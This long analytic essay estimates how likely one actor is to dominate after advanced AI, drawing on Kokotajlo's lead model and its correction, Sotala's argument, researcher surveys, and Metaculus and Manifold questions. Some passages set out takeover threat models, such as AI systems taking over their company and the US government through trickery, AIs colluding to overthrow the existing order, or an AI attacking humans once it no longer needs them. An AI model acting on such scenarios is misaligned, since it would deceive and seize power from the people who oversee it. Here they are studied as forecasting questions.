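Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project could pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world. In the model, many projects search for new ideas, which they can publish or hoard. Each project can use all the published ideas and its own hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 50 more and its nearest rival 20. The leader can use 1,050 ideas and the rival 1,020, even if the rest of the world publishes a hundred ideas for every one the leader discovers. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's hoard will grow faster than its rival's.

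This works only if the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't work 10 to 100 times faster just because research does. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would do better, because a single organisation leaks much less than an entire economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

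He has since reported evidence that points the other way. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that security experts inside and outside the AI companies find it really hard to stop a determined attempt by the Chinese government to steal a company's secrets. He also said the companies weren't trying very hard to prevent such theft, because the necessary precautions would slow them down.

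Hoarding also costs money, but Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. He gave the example of DeepMind, which he said was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. Readers replied that in an economy growing this fast, AI research might take a tenth of world output, and a backer who was rich one year would be relatively poor the next. Kokotajlo found this at least somewhat plausible. He suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy, so that the secret project's budget would grow with it. Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

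The other projects might also form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo thought sharing AI research would be harder for them than joining a trade embargo. He added that a successful coalition could count as a project with a DSA. This is a reasonable defence of his estimate, but it stretches the meaning of "single project", and a coalition of most of the world would be very different from a company that had overtaken everyone else.

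In Kokotajlo's sketch of how a soft takeoff might unfold, the leading companies stop publishing their discoveries, and one of them is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months equals 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. This doesn't match the rest of the post, where progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so six months equals 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his threshold of thirty years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

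### Ideas and calendar time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. A lead in ideas is the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks. A lead in calendar time is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. A lead of 30 ideas is worth three years if the rival gains 10 ideas a year, but only 0.3 years if it gains 100.

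Suppose the Industrial Revolution produced 10 ideas a year, so a thirty-year lead was worth 300 ideas. A three-year lead at 10 times that pace is also worth 300 ideas, as is a 0.3-year lead at 100 times the pace. Kokotajlo's claim that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up therefore means that a DSA always takes a lead of about 300 ideas. But a company that is three years ahead before the speed-up, at 10 ideas a year, leads by only 30 ideas, a tenth of what it needs. Its lead seemed large enough because Kokotajlo compared a lead from before the speed-up with the lead needed afterwards.

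Whether the company can get from 30 to 300 depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo wrote that if projects share nothing, they are like two identical cars that join a highway by the same ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposed that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research. In that case, most of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

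A simple equation puts numbers on this. Suppose each project makes its own discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and the rival differs from the leader only in lacking its hoard. If s is the share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself, and progress becomes k times faster, a lead of 30 ideas grows to approximately:

Lead in ideas = 30 × k^s

Dividing this by the new number of ideas per year gives the lead in calendar time.

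| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Lead at 10 times the pace | Lead at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 ideas, or 3.6 months | 30 ideas, or 11 days |
| 10% | 38 ideas, or 4.5 months | 48 ideas, or 17 days |
| 30% | 60 ideas, or 7 months | 119 ideas, or 6 weeks |
| 50% | 95 ideas, or 11 months | 300 ideas, or 3.6 months |
| 100% | 300 ideas, or 3 years | 3,000 ideas, or 3 years |
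| Needed for a DSA | 300 ideas, or 3 years | 300 ideas, or 3.6 months |

If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, it ends up with less than a sixth of the 300 ideas it needs, even at 100 times the pace. To reach 300, it would have to find half of its new ideas itself at that pace, and all of them at 10 times the pace. Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion without the equation. He wrote that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

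A reader asked whether the ability to gain a DSA should depend on ideas rather than calendar time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his own model "a bit janky". He thought historical data would be good evidence for a model based on ideas if it showed that the lead a state needs, in years, had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

### What he kept and what he withdrew

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) during a soft takeoff, and that such leads are reasonably common today. He withdrew the claim that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He did not replace the 30% with another number, but he wrote in the comments that the argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the stronger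 the force against a DSA. This suggests a probability below 30%, but it does not show how far below.

He also recommended that the forum LessWrong leave the original post out of its review of the best writing of 2019. One reader disagreed, because the flaw didn't refute the title's claim that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a DSA. Kokotajlo accepted this. But that claim is compatible with a probability of 1% as well as 30%, so it is little help to a forecaster.

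There is also some reason to doubt that long leads are common. When Kokotajlo asked for examples of organisations at least three years ahead of their competitors, people suggested Google's search engine and Xerox PARC, a laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s. PARC lost its lead when manufacturers were making so many personal computers that it could no longer stay ahead of what the public could buy. Someone else warned that a project may look far ahead only because its competitors don't share its goal, as with NASA and crewed flights to the Moon.

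Kokotajlo thought a DSA was still likely if research was concentrated enough. He wrote that it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. (This share of research is unrelated to his 30% probability.) The table above seems to contradict him because it assumes that the rival is as productive as the leader. Suppose the world discovers 1,000 ideas a year, of which the leader hoards 300, its nearest rival hoards 100, and everyone can use the rest. The leader gains 200 ideas a year on its rival, so from a level start it is 300 ahead after eighteen months. If the rival hoarded 250 ideas a year, the same lead would take six years. If the world discovered only 100 ideas a year and the two projects' shares were 30% and 10%, it would take fifteen years. Kokotajlo's suggestion is therefore plausible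 for the fastest takeoffs in his range, provided that no other company is nearly as large as the leader.

Christiano had agreed that a major power might eventually be able to win a war easily, but he did not extend this to companies. Kokotajlo answered that he pictured a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. This route makes the company's initial size less important, though its rivals could lobby the same government.

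By then he also found a different scenario more plausible, in which powerful AI systems join together and overthrow the existing order. This could happen without any single project being ahead. If the coalition stayed united, it would still count as one dominant actor, so an estimate that covers only single projects would understate the probability of a unipolar outcome.

### An advantage in one field

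The toy model treats all ideas as equally useful, but a few ideas in the right field might matter more than hundreds elsewhere. Kaj Sotala made a similar argument in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). He thought we should ask which abilities an AI needs for a DSA and how good it must be at them compared with humans, not just whether takeoff will be soft or hard. If attack is easier than defence in some crucial field, such as a type of weapon, a small edge there might be enough for a DSA.

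Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. But Schneier added that society has mostly won so far, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, and he asked whether this will continue as technology advances.

How capable the AI must be also depends on its goals. An AI that cares about the people now alive would have to take over without killing many of them, which may require more sophisticated methods. An AI that doesn't care about people could use more destructive methods, but if it depends on human-run power stations, it can't safely attack until it can replace them. Sotala allowed that an AI might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild if it expected humans to destroy it. One of his readers added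 that as people automate more of the economy, it will become easier for an AI to manage without them.

Sotala gave no probability. His argument does not require a thirty-year lead across all technology, so Kokotajlo's mistake doesn't affect it. However, if a small edge is enough, several actors might get one at about the same time. A small edge leads to a single dominant actor only if its holder can disable its rivals before they respond and then keep an economy running. Kokotajlo raised a related doubt in 2021. Progress may come in jumps that put different projects ahead in different fields, and if taking over the world requires many different abilities, these advantages may roughly cancel out.

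### Kokotajlo's later statements

Kokotajlo returned to the question in August 2025, in response to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In that paper, Tom Davidson asked whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He thought the United States or China probably could, but only with a concerted effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. He thought a single company was less likely to succeed, but still found it "strikingly plausible".

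In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that the leader would not need such an effort. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to take apart a new product and learn to copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that pace, he wrote, a six-month lead should be worth about fifty years in military terms. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or maybe only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

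This resembles his 2019 argument, but the correction weakens this version less because Kokotajlo now imagines AI systems doing nearly all the leader's research inside its own data centres. The leader then gets little from public research, so its lead in time stays constant. The argument still requires a six-month lead to remain once progress is 100 times faster. If the leader relied on public research in the early stages, a six-month lead at the start could shrink to a few weeks.

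Davidson replied that other countries would also have powerful AI, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since whoever copies a product starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would be almost this fast if both sides had similarly capable AI. But he expected the followers' systems to be much worse during the months that mattered. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap could be a very large advantage during such an explosion.

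They still disagreed, mostly about how fast the leader could build factories and robots before others caught up. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI reached human level, so nine doublings would take about nine years at that pace. He acknowledged that better AI could make this much faster, and came to think a company had a better chance than he had assumed, but he would still bet against it.

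In this exchange, Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 5% and less than 50% that a company's superintelligent AI systems could go from designing extremely advanced machines to building them in under three months. That range is only about how quickly superintelligence could transform industry. It assumes that the company already has superintelligence and leaves out the chance that one company is far enough ahead, so it isn't a revision of his 30% estimate.

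His scenario *AI 2027* can't replace the 30% estimate either, because a series of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. He told Lawfare, a law and national security website, that at each point in the scenario his team wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. If the scenario had ten steps and each had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about an 11% chance of happening.

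## Surveys and polls of AI safety researchers

Kokotajlo's 30% and Hanson's "much less than one percent" are individual judgements, and surveys can show whether other researchers agree. None of the surveys and polls covered here included a question about the chance of a unipolar outcome at each takeoff speed, but several included questions about parts of the problem. AI safety researchers answered some of these surveys and polls, and machine-learning researchers in general answered others.

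### Which catastrophe, if there is one

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five (56%) answered. They were asked to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that the catastrophe had taken the form of each of five scenarios, or of something else. Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

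| Scenario | What happens | Could one actor end up dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination | Yes, by definition |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs, trained by accident to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans lose all influence or die out | Yes, if one AI or a coalition of AIs prevails |
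| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Possibly, but the description leaves open who gains it |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Yes, if one side wins and keeps control |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe | Yes, for instance through a permanent dictatorship |

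The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents therefore gave a single fast-rising superintelligence about the same probability as a group of influence-seeking AIs. A quarter of respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. For every scenario, at least one respondent's answer was 70% or higher. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

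These answers are evidence against the idea that most safety researchers in 2020 expected one AI to take over. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may only have decided that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

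However, the 10–12.5% leaves out every future in which one actor dominates without a catastrophe, so it is not the chance of a unipolar world. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that such a catastrophe takes the "Superintelligence" form at 12%. The scenario then has an overall probability of 2.4%. If the respondent thinks one actor would dominate in 10% of the futures without a catastrophe, their overall probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 10.4%. If they think the share is 60%, it is at least 50.4%. Their survey answer would be the same in both cases. These totals are minimums because any of the other catastrophe scenarios could also leave one actor in charge.

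The "Superintelligence" description also combines a single AI with a quick rise, so we can't tell from the answers how much the chance of one AI taking over depends on takeoff speed. A respondent who gives the scenario 12%, and thinks 15% of catastrophes would follow a fast takeoff, must believe that one hostile AI takes over in 80% of those catastrophes. If the respondent thinks 60% would follow a fast takeoff, the same 12% implies a figure of only 20%.

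### Asking about a DSA and about speed

In November 2020, a LessWrong page called "AGI Predictions" included questions for readers on whether a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and whether takeoff would be slow by Christiano's output test.

Even a full list of answers to these two questions would not give the chance of a DSA at each speed. Suppose one reader gives an 80% chance of a slow takeoff and a 30% chance of a DSA, and another gives 30% and 60%. If they agree on the chance of a DSA at each speed, it must be 18% after a slow takeoff and 78% after a fast one. But the first reader might think the chance is 30% at any speed, and the second 60% at any speed, because they disagree about something else, such as how well projects can keep secrets. To tell these cases apart, the page would have needed a question about the chance of a DSA *given* a slow takeoff.

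### What machine-learning researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, whether or not they work on safety, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 participants. The takeoff questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

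One question summarised the argument for an intelligence explosion, and participants estimated how likely it was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Other questions were about what the world would be like 2 and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. The medians below come from an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

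| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

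The medians barely changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. Each participant received some of the questions, so only about 300 people answered each of these in 2023. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

The last two rows are close to a question about takeoff speed in Bostrom's sense. A 10% chance within 2 years and a 60% chance within 30 years imply a 50% chance of between 2 and 30 years, and a 40% chance of later or never. A fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, therefore has at most a 10% chance, and probably much less. The survey doesn't break down the 50% any further, so it is unclear how much of it belongs under moderate takeoff and how much under slow.

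Even so, these medians can replace the invented probabilities of each takeoff speed in the earlier example. There, the chances of a unipolar outcome were 80%, 40% and 10% for fast, moderate and slow takeoff, and the total was 39%. If we keep those chances but use the survey's probabilities for speed, counting "later or never" as slow, the total falls to between 13% and 32%. The 13% comes from a 0% chance of fast takeoff and a 10% chance of moderate takeoff, and the 32% comes from chances of 10% and 50%. A forecaster who trusts these researchers on speed, but gets the conditional chances from Bostrom's argument, should probably put the chance of a unipolar outcome below 50%.

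The survey may measure takeoff from too late a starting point to be used this way. It starts from high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat humans at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. If AI takes over most AI research years earlier, much of the takeoff could be finished by then. The participants might therefore give low odds to a sudden jump after that point while still expecting very fast progress before it.

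AI Impacts ran the latest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the median estimated chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%. The report does not cover the survey's results on an intelligence explosion. The earlier date is not evidence of a faster takeoff, because a forecaster can expect human-level AI soon and still expect slow progress afterwards.

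### Questions about concentrated power

The 2023 edition also listed eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. None was about one actor dominating the world. The closest was "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", which 73% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. But this could also happen in a multipolar world, with many dictators each controlling their own country. 71% also thought this level of concern was warranted for AI worsening economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. Two more scenarios involved powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, but didn't specify whether one system would overcome all the others. Grace and colleagues point out that a high level of concern may mean that a scenario seems likely, disastrous, or both.

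In a larger study of AI risk, experts did name concentrated power as a concern. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) lists "power centralization" among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5% of the experts named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts also gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions.

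That 10% is not a probability of a unipolar outcome either. The study's threshold for catastrophe is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Five companies that jointly ruined a few democracies might meet it without any of them dominating the others. A state might also come to dominate the world with too little bloodshed or economic damage to reach the threshold.

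A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 28.2% chose structural effects as the main risk, a category that includes the concentration of power in a few companies, but a few companies are still several actors. Cybernews also asked when AI would be able to improve itself with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought it already could, while 35% expected this to take between 3 and 25 years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move these percentages by eight or nine points in either direction.

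### Rivalry first, dominance later

In June 2026, CaML, a group that works on AI alignment, published a set of polls on the EA Forum titled *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026). One asked whether readers agreed that "multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". The statement is about how bad a multipolar world would be, so a reader could fully agree and still think such a world will never exist. The organisers explained under the post that full agreement meant the statement was definitely true, and that partial disagreement meant it was probably false.

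The comments are more useful than the poll question because some readers explained which worlds they had in mind. One thought fierce competition among several actors was quite likely in the short term, expected either a dominant winner or more cooperation in the long run, and averaged the two predictions to choose an answer. This reader also doubted that the strongest laboratory at the start would necessarily win, because the others might gang up on it. Another did not expect a multipolar world to stay multipolar, and referred to Consensus-1, the AI that American and Chinese systems jointly build in one ending of *AI 2027*.

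When a poll doesn't specify a date, respondents who average their predictions for different dates can give a misleading answer. A respondent who puts the chance of one dominant actor at 20% five years after superintelligence and 70% a century later would average the two to 45%, which isn't their view for either date.

Other comments show how easily polarity can be confused with the quality of the outcome. One reader expected people to settle for a future that, by the reader's own standards, loses 90% of its value, but attributed this to people's values, not to the number of powerful actors. Another noted that a unipolar world could also lose most of its value if the dominant actor made its mistakes permanent. Researchers studying polarity would have to ask separately how many actors will be in control and how well things will go.

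### Who answered, and when

The people in Clarke's sample mostly work on AI risk because they take it seriously, and many of them know each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the field a "small world" and notes that critics still contest many of its premises. If several respondents formed their views in the same conversations, the 75 answers may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones. Clarke's survey is good evidence of what the field believed in 2020, but weaker evidence that those beliefs were right.

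Surveys of machine-learning researchers probably have a different bias. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. This matters for questions about takeoff because those researchers can best see how much AI already speeds up their work. Low response rates, about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, add to the uncertainty, although most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023.

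Small changes in wording can also shift the answers a great deal. In 2023, half of the AI Impacts participants named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half gave the probability for certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw the odds of some rare events. A question about a "unipolar world", which people already define in several ways, would probably be at least as sensitive to wording.

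No large survey appears to have asked for the chance of a unipolar outcome at each takeoff speed. The closest is a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2025). They asked 8 experts and 10 people with outstanding forecasting records to predict the effects on society under several hypothetical conditions related to faster AI research. With only 18 participants, one or two people can change a median considerably. A larger version could define three lengths of takeoff, state who counts as an actor, and ask for the chance that one actor could overrule all the others ten years later. Respondents should also estimate how likely each length is, so that readers could calculate the overall chance of one actor dominating.

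Conditional answers would also go out of date less quickly. Opinions about speed have changed since the surveys of safety researchers described here. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed set to happen in 2027. That month, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

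If safety researchers had estimated the chance of one actor dominating under each takeoff speed in 2020, a forecaster who now expects faster progress could keep those estimates and change only how likely each speed is. In the invented example, moving twenty percentage points from slow to fast takeoff raises the overall chance of dominance from 39% to 53%. Clarke's survey can't be adjusted this way because its respondents gave one number for a scenario that already assumed a quick rise.

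## Forecasting platforms: from 6% to 64%, depending on the question

Unlike most surveys, forecasting platforms let people revise their answers while a question is open and score them once it is settled. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Both sites have questions about one actor dominating after advanced AI, and in late 2025 their figures ranged from 6% to 64%. Some of that gap is probably disagreement, but much of it comes from the questions' very different criteria.

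### One AI system and half of world output

Metaculus opened its question "Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?" in November 2023. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term, but the question uses an economic test. It resolves Yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI, the single most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world output. An AI counts as transformative if it raises economic growth to 20–30% a year. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted the test in a LessWrong comment.

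Pfau gave the community forecast as 45%, apparently in August 2024. The Metaculus forecast was 50% at some point between October 2024 and February 2025, when 54 people had forecast and the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 74%. By November 2025, it was 33%, with 59 forecasters.

The median could have fallen from 50% to 33% even if very few people came to think a single winner less likely. If the forecasts between 17% and 50% were evenly spread, about seven of the 54 lay between 33% and 50%. Five newcomers below 33%, plus four or five people moving from above that level to below it, would then have lowered the median to 33%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so even fewer might have been enough.

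The test is demanding. If output grows by 25% a year for the whole five years, it ends up about three times as large, and two-thirds of it is new. If AI only adds to what people already produce, the leading system has to account for about 74% of the new output to reach half of the total. At 20% growth it needs 84%, and at 30% it needs 68%. A smaller share could be enough if the system also took over work people used to do.

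It is also unclear how a referee would attribute output to an AI system. Without electricity, world output would probably fall by far more than half, yet electricity companies earn only a few percent of it. Similarly, a referee could answer Yes by estimating how much output would be lost without the leading AI, or No by adding up its earnings.

Read literally, the question also resolves No if transformative AI doesn't arrive in time. Someone who gives it an 80% chance of arriving, and a 41% chance of producing a singleton if it does, should enter 33%. This matters because other forecasts on the site are well short of 20–30% growth. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can do) was 7.41%, a rate at which output would take nearly ten years to double. Only 35 people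 had answered, and they may not be the same people who forecast on the singleton question. But anyone who agreed with them would think AGI could exist for years before the singleton question's five-year period started.

### One company, five years after AGI

The growth forecast belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions covering futures in which AGI does not cause human extinction, unless a question specifies otherwise. Two of the questions are about companies: Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

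The median community forecast for a company dominating the economy was 7% in October 2024. The mean was 14.1%, so a minority of the 32 forecasters must have thought it much more likely than the rest. The forecast was still 7% a few months later, when there were 54 forecasters and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 2% to 16%. It fell to 3% in July 2025 and was back at 6% by November. The forecast for a company becoming a military power was 10% in January 2025, with the middle half of estimates between 5% and 26%, and 6% that November. With 50 or 60 forecasters, shifts of three or four points are hard to tell from noise, even when they halve or double the forecast.

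In October 2026, Metaculus put the chance that a for-profit corporation builds the first AGI at 87%, and the chance that a government project does at 11%. So the low figures on the two company questions aren't explained by forecasters expecting governments to build AGI. Forecasters seem to think that a company will probably build it first but almost certainly won't end up running the economy. A company might lose control of its AI, for instance to a government. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. If that government then dominated the world, the outcome would be unipolar, but both company questions could still resolve No.

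Leaving out extinction makes little difference to most of these forecasters, who gave it a 1% chance within five years of AGI. It matters far more to the person who wrote the military question, who put his chance of doom at around 60% in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. If he meant extinction caused by AGI, and accepted the 6% estimate for the other 40% of futures, his overall chance of a company becoming a military power would be 2.4%. The excluded futures would include any in which one AI took control and then killed everyone, which is also a unipolar outcome.

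### One superintelligence and every government

The highest platform figure is for Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. The question comes from a list of personal beliefs that the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis keeps on his website. It resolves Yes if there is only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. The price was 64% in both April and December 2025.

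Anthis himself is more confident, and in *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis 2021) he first put the probability at 65%, then raised it to 70% in February 2023 and 75% in November 2024. Both times, he said he had come to expect AGI sooner. Earlier AGI isn't in itself a reason to expect one winner, since rivals may also get there sooner, and Anthis doesn't explain the connection. In March 2026 he brought his median date for AGI forward again, from 2036 to 2032, but kept the probability at 75%. He warns readers to take the whole list with a "chunk of salt", and he deliberately doesn't argue for his answers there.

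In the comments on Manifold, Anthis explained that, to count, the first superintelligence has to become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. Whichever happens first settles the question, so a later race between several superintelligences can't change the answer. He also ruled out systems that are brilliant in only one domain, because otherwise he would need special exceptions for AI systems that already existed. His list defines a superintelligence as at least ten times smarter than the average human, though he concedes that "times" is very vague here because an IQ of 1,000 has practically no meaning.

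One trader objected that several superintelligences might appear with different strengths, none of them broad enough to dominate. Anthis agreed that specialisation affects the odds and confirmed that the market would resolve to No if there were several superintelligences but no singleton.

The Manifold market could resolve Yes without a unipolar outcome. An AI could be more powerful than the US government and still lose to the United States, China and Europe together, or it could let other developers build their own superintelligences. The market should also resolve No in some cases where one actor wins, such as if two superintelligences appeared a month apart, before either had become more powerful than the governments, and one then defeated the other.

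### Which figures can both be right

| Question | Who might dominate | Test | Time limit | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, singleton | One AI system, whoever owns it | More than half of world output | Five years after transformative AI | 33% (November 2025) |
| Metaculus, economy | One AI company | Dominates the world economy | Five years after AGI | 6% (November 2025) |
| Metaculus, military | Any AI company | Is a military power | Five years after AGI | 6% (November 2025) |
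| Manifold | The first superintelligence | More powerful than any single government before a second one exists | None before 2300 | 64% (December 2025) |
| Anthis | The first superintelligence | As on Manifold | None | 75% (since November 2024) |

The 33% for one AI system and the 6% for one company are consistent. Suppose people use the same system to produce 60% of world output, and pay its developer a tenth of what they produce with it. The system passes the output test, but the company takes in only 6% of world output, which hardly counts as dominating the economy. If the users also control their own copies, nobody dominates, and the world is multipolar even though the question resolves Yes. The 33% overstates the chance of one dominant actor to the extent that it includes such cases, and understates it to the extent that it leaves out actors who take power without producing half of world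 output.

The 6% for a company and Manifold's 64% can also both be right. For example, the 64% could consist of 20 points for a government taking over the leading project, 20 for an AI that no one controls, 18 for a company that holds the power but needs more than five years to turn it into economic dominance, and 6 for a company that dominates the economy within five years. This breakdown is invented, and it ignores that the company questions exclude extinction, but none of the numbers is absurd.

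The 33% and the 64% are harder to reconcile. Both questions are about AI systems rather than companies, so the difference has to come from power, output and timing. Anyone who accepts both figures must believe that in at least 31% of futures, one superintelligence outgrows every government without accounting for half of world output in time. This could happen if growth never reached 20%, if it reached 20% so long before superintelligence that the five years ran out first, or if the AI had no interest in output. But 31% is a lot to assign to such cases, because an AI that can overrule governments and wants more resources would probably take over most of the economy fairly soon. The two figures also come from different small groups of people, and the traders could see the high probability Anthis gave on his list. The people on Manifold probably think a single winner is more likely than the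 people on Metaculus do.

The two 6% figures don't conflict. Together they imply that the chance of at least one of the two events happening is between 6% (if they always happen together) and 12% (if they never do).

Anthis's 75% and Manifold's 64% are a plain disagreement, because they are answers to the same question.

### Few forecasters and distant dates

Traders on Manifold have very little reason to correct a price they think is wrong. The market displayed 18 participants and a sum of 321 in Manifold's play money, while a new account comes with 1,000. If Anthis bought at 64% and his own estimate of 75% was right, he could expect to make about 17% on his stake. That is about 1% a year if the market settled in 2040, and about 0.06% a year if it settled in 2300. Probably hardly anybody looked, so a price that stays at 64% for eight months is poor evidence that traders considered the news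 and found it irrelevant.

A market on domination can understate the chance that one superintelligence will dominate, because traders can't collect their winnings if that AI kills them or makes their money useless. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* raised the same problem with markets on whether AI will kill everyone, which he called "mana-weighted polls" after Manifold's currency. If the true chance of a Yes were 64%, and nobody could collect in half of the Yes outcomes, a trader who cared only about profit would pay no more than 47%. In a market this small, though, the bias may be minor compared with the whims of a few people.

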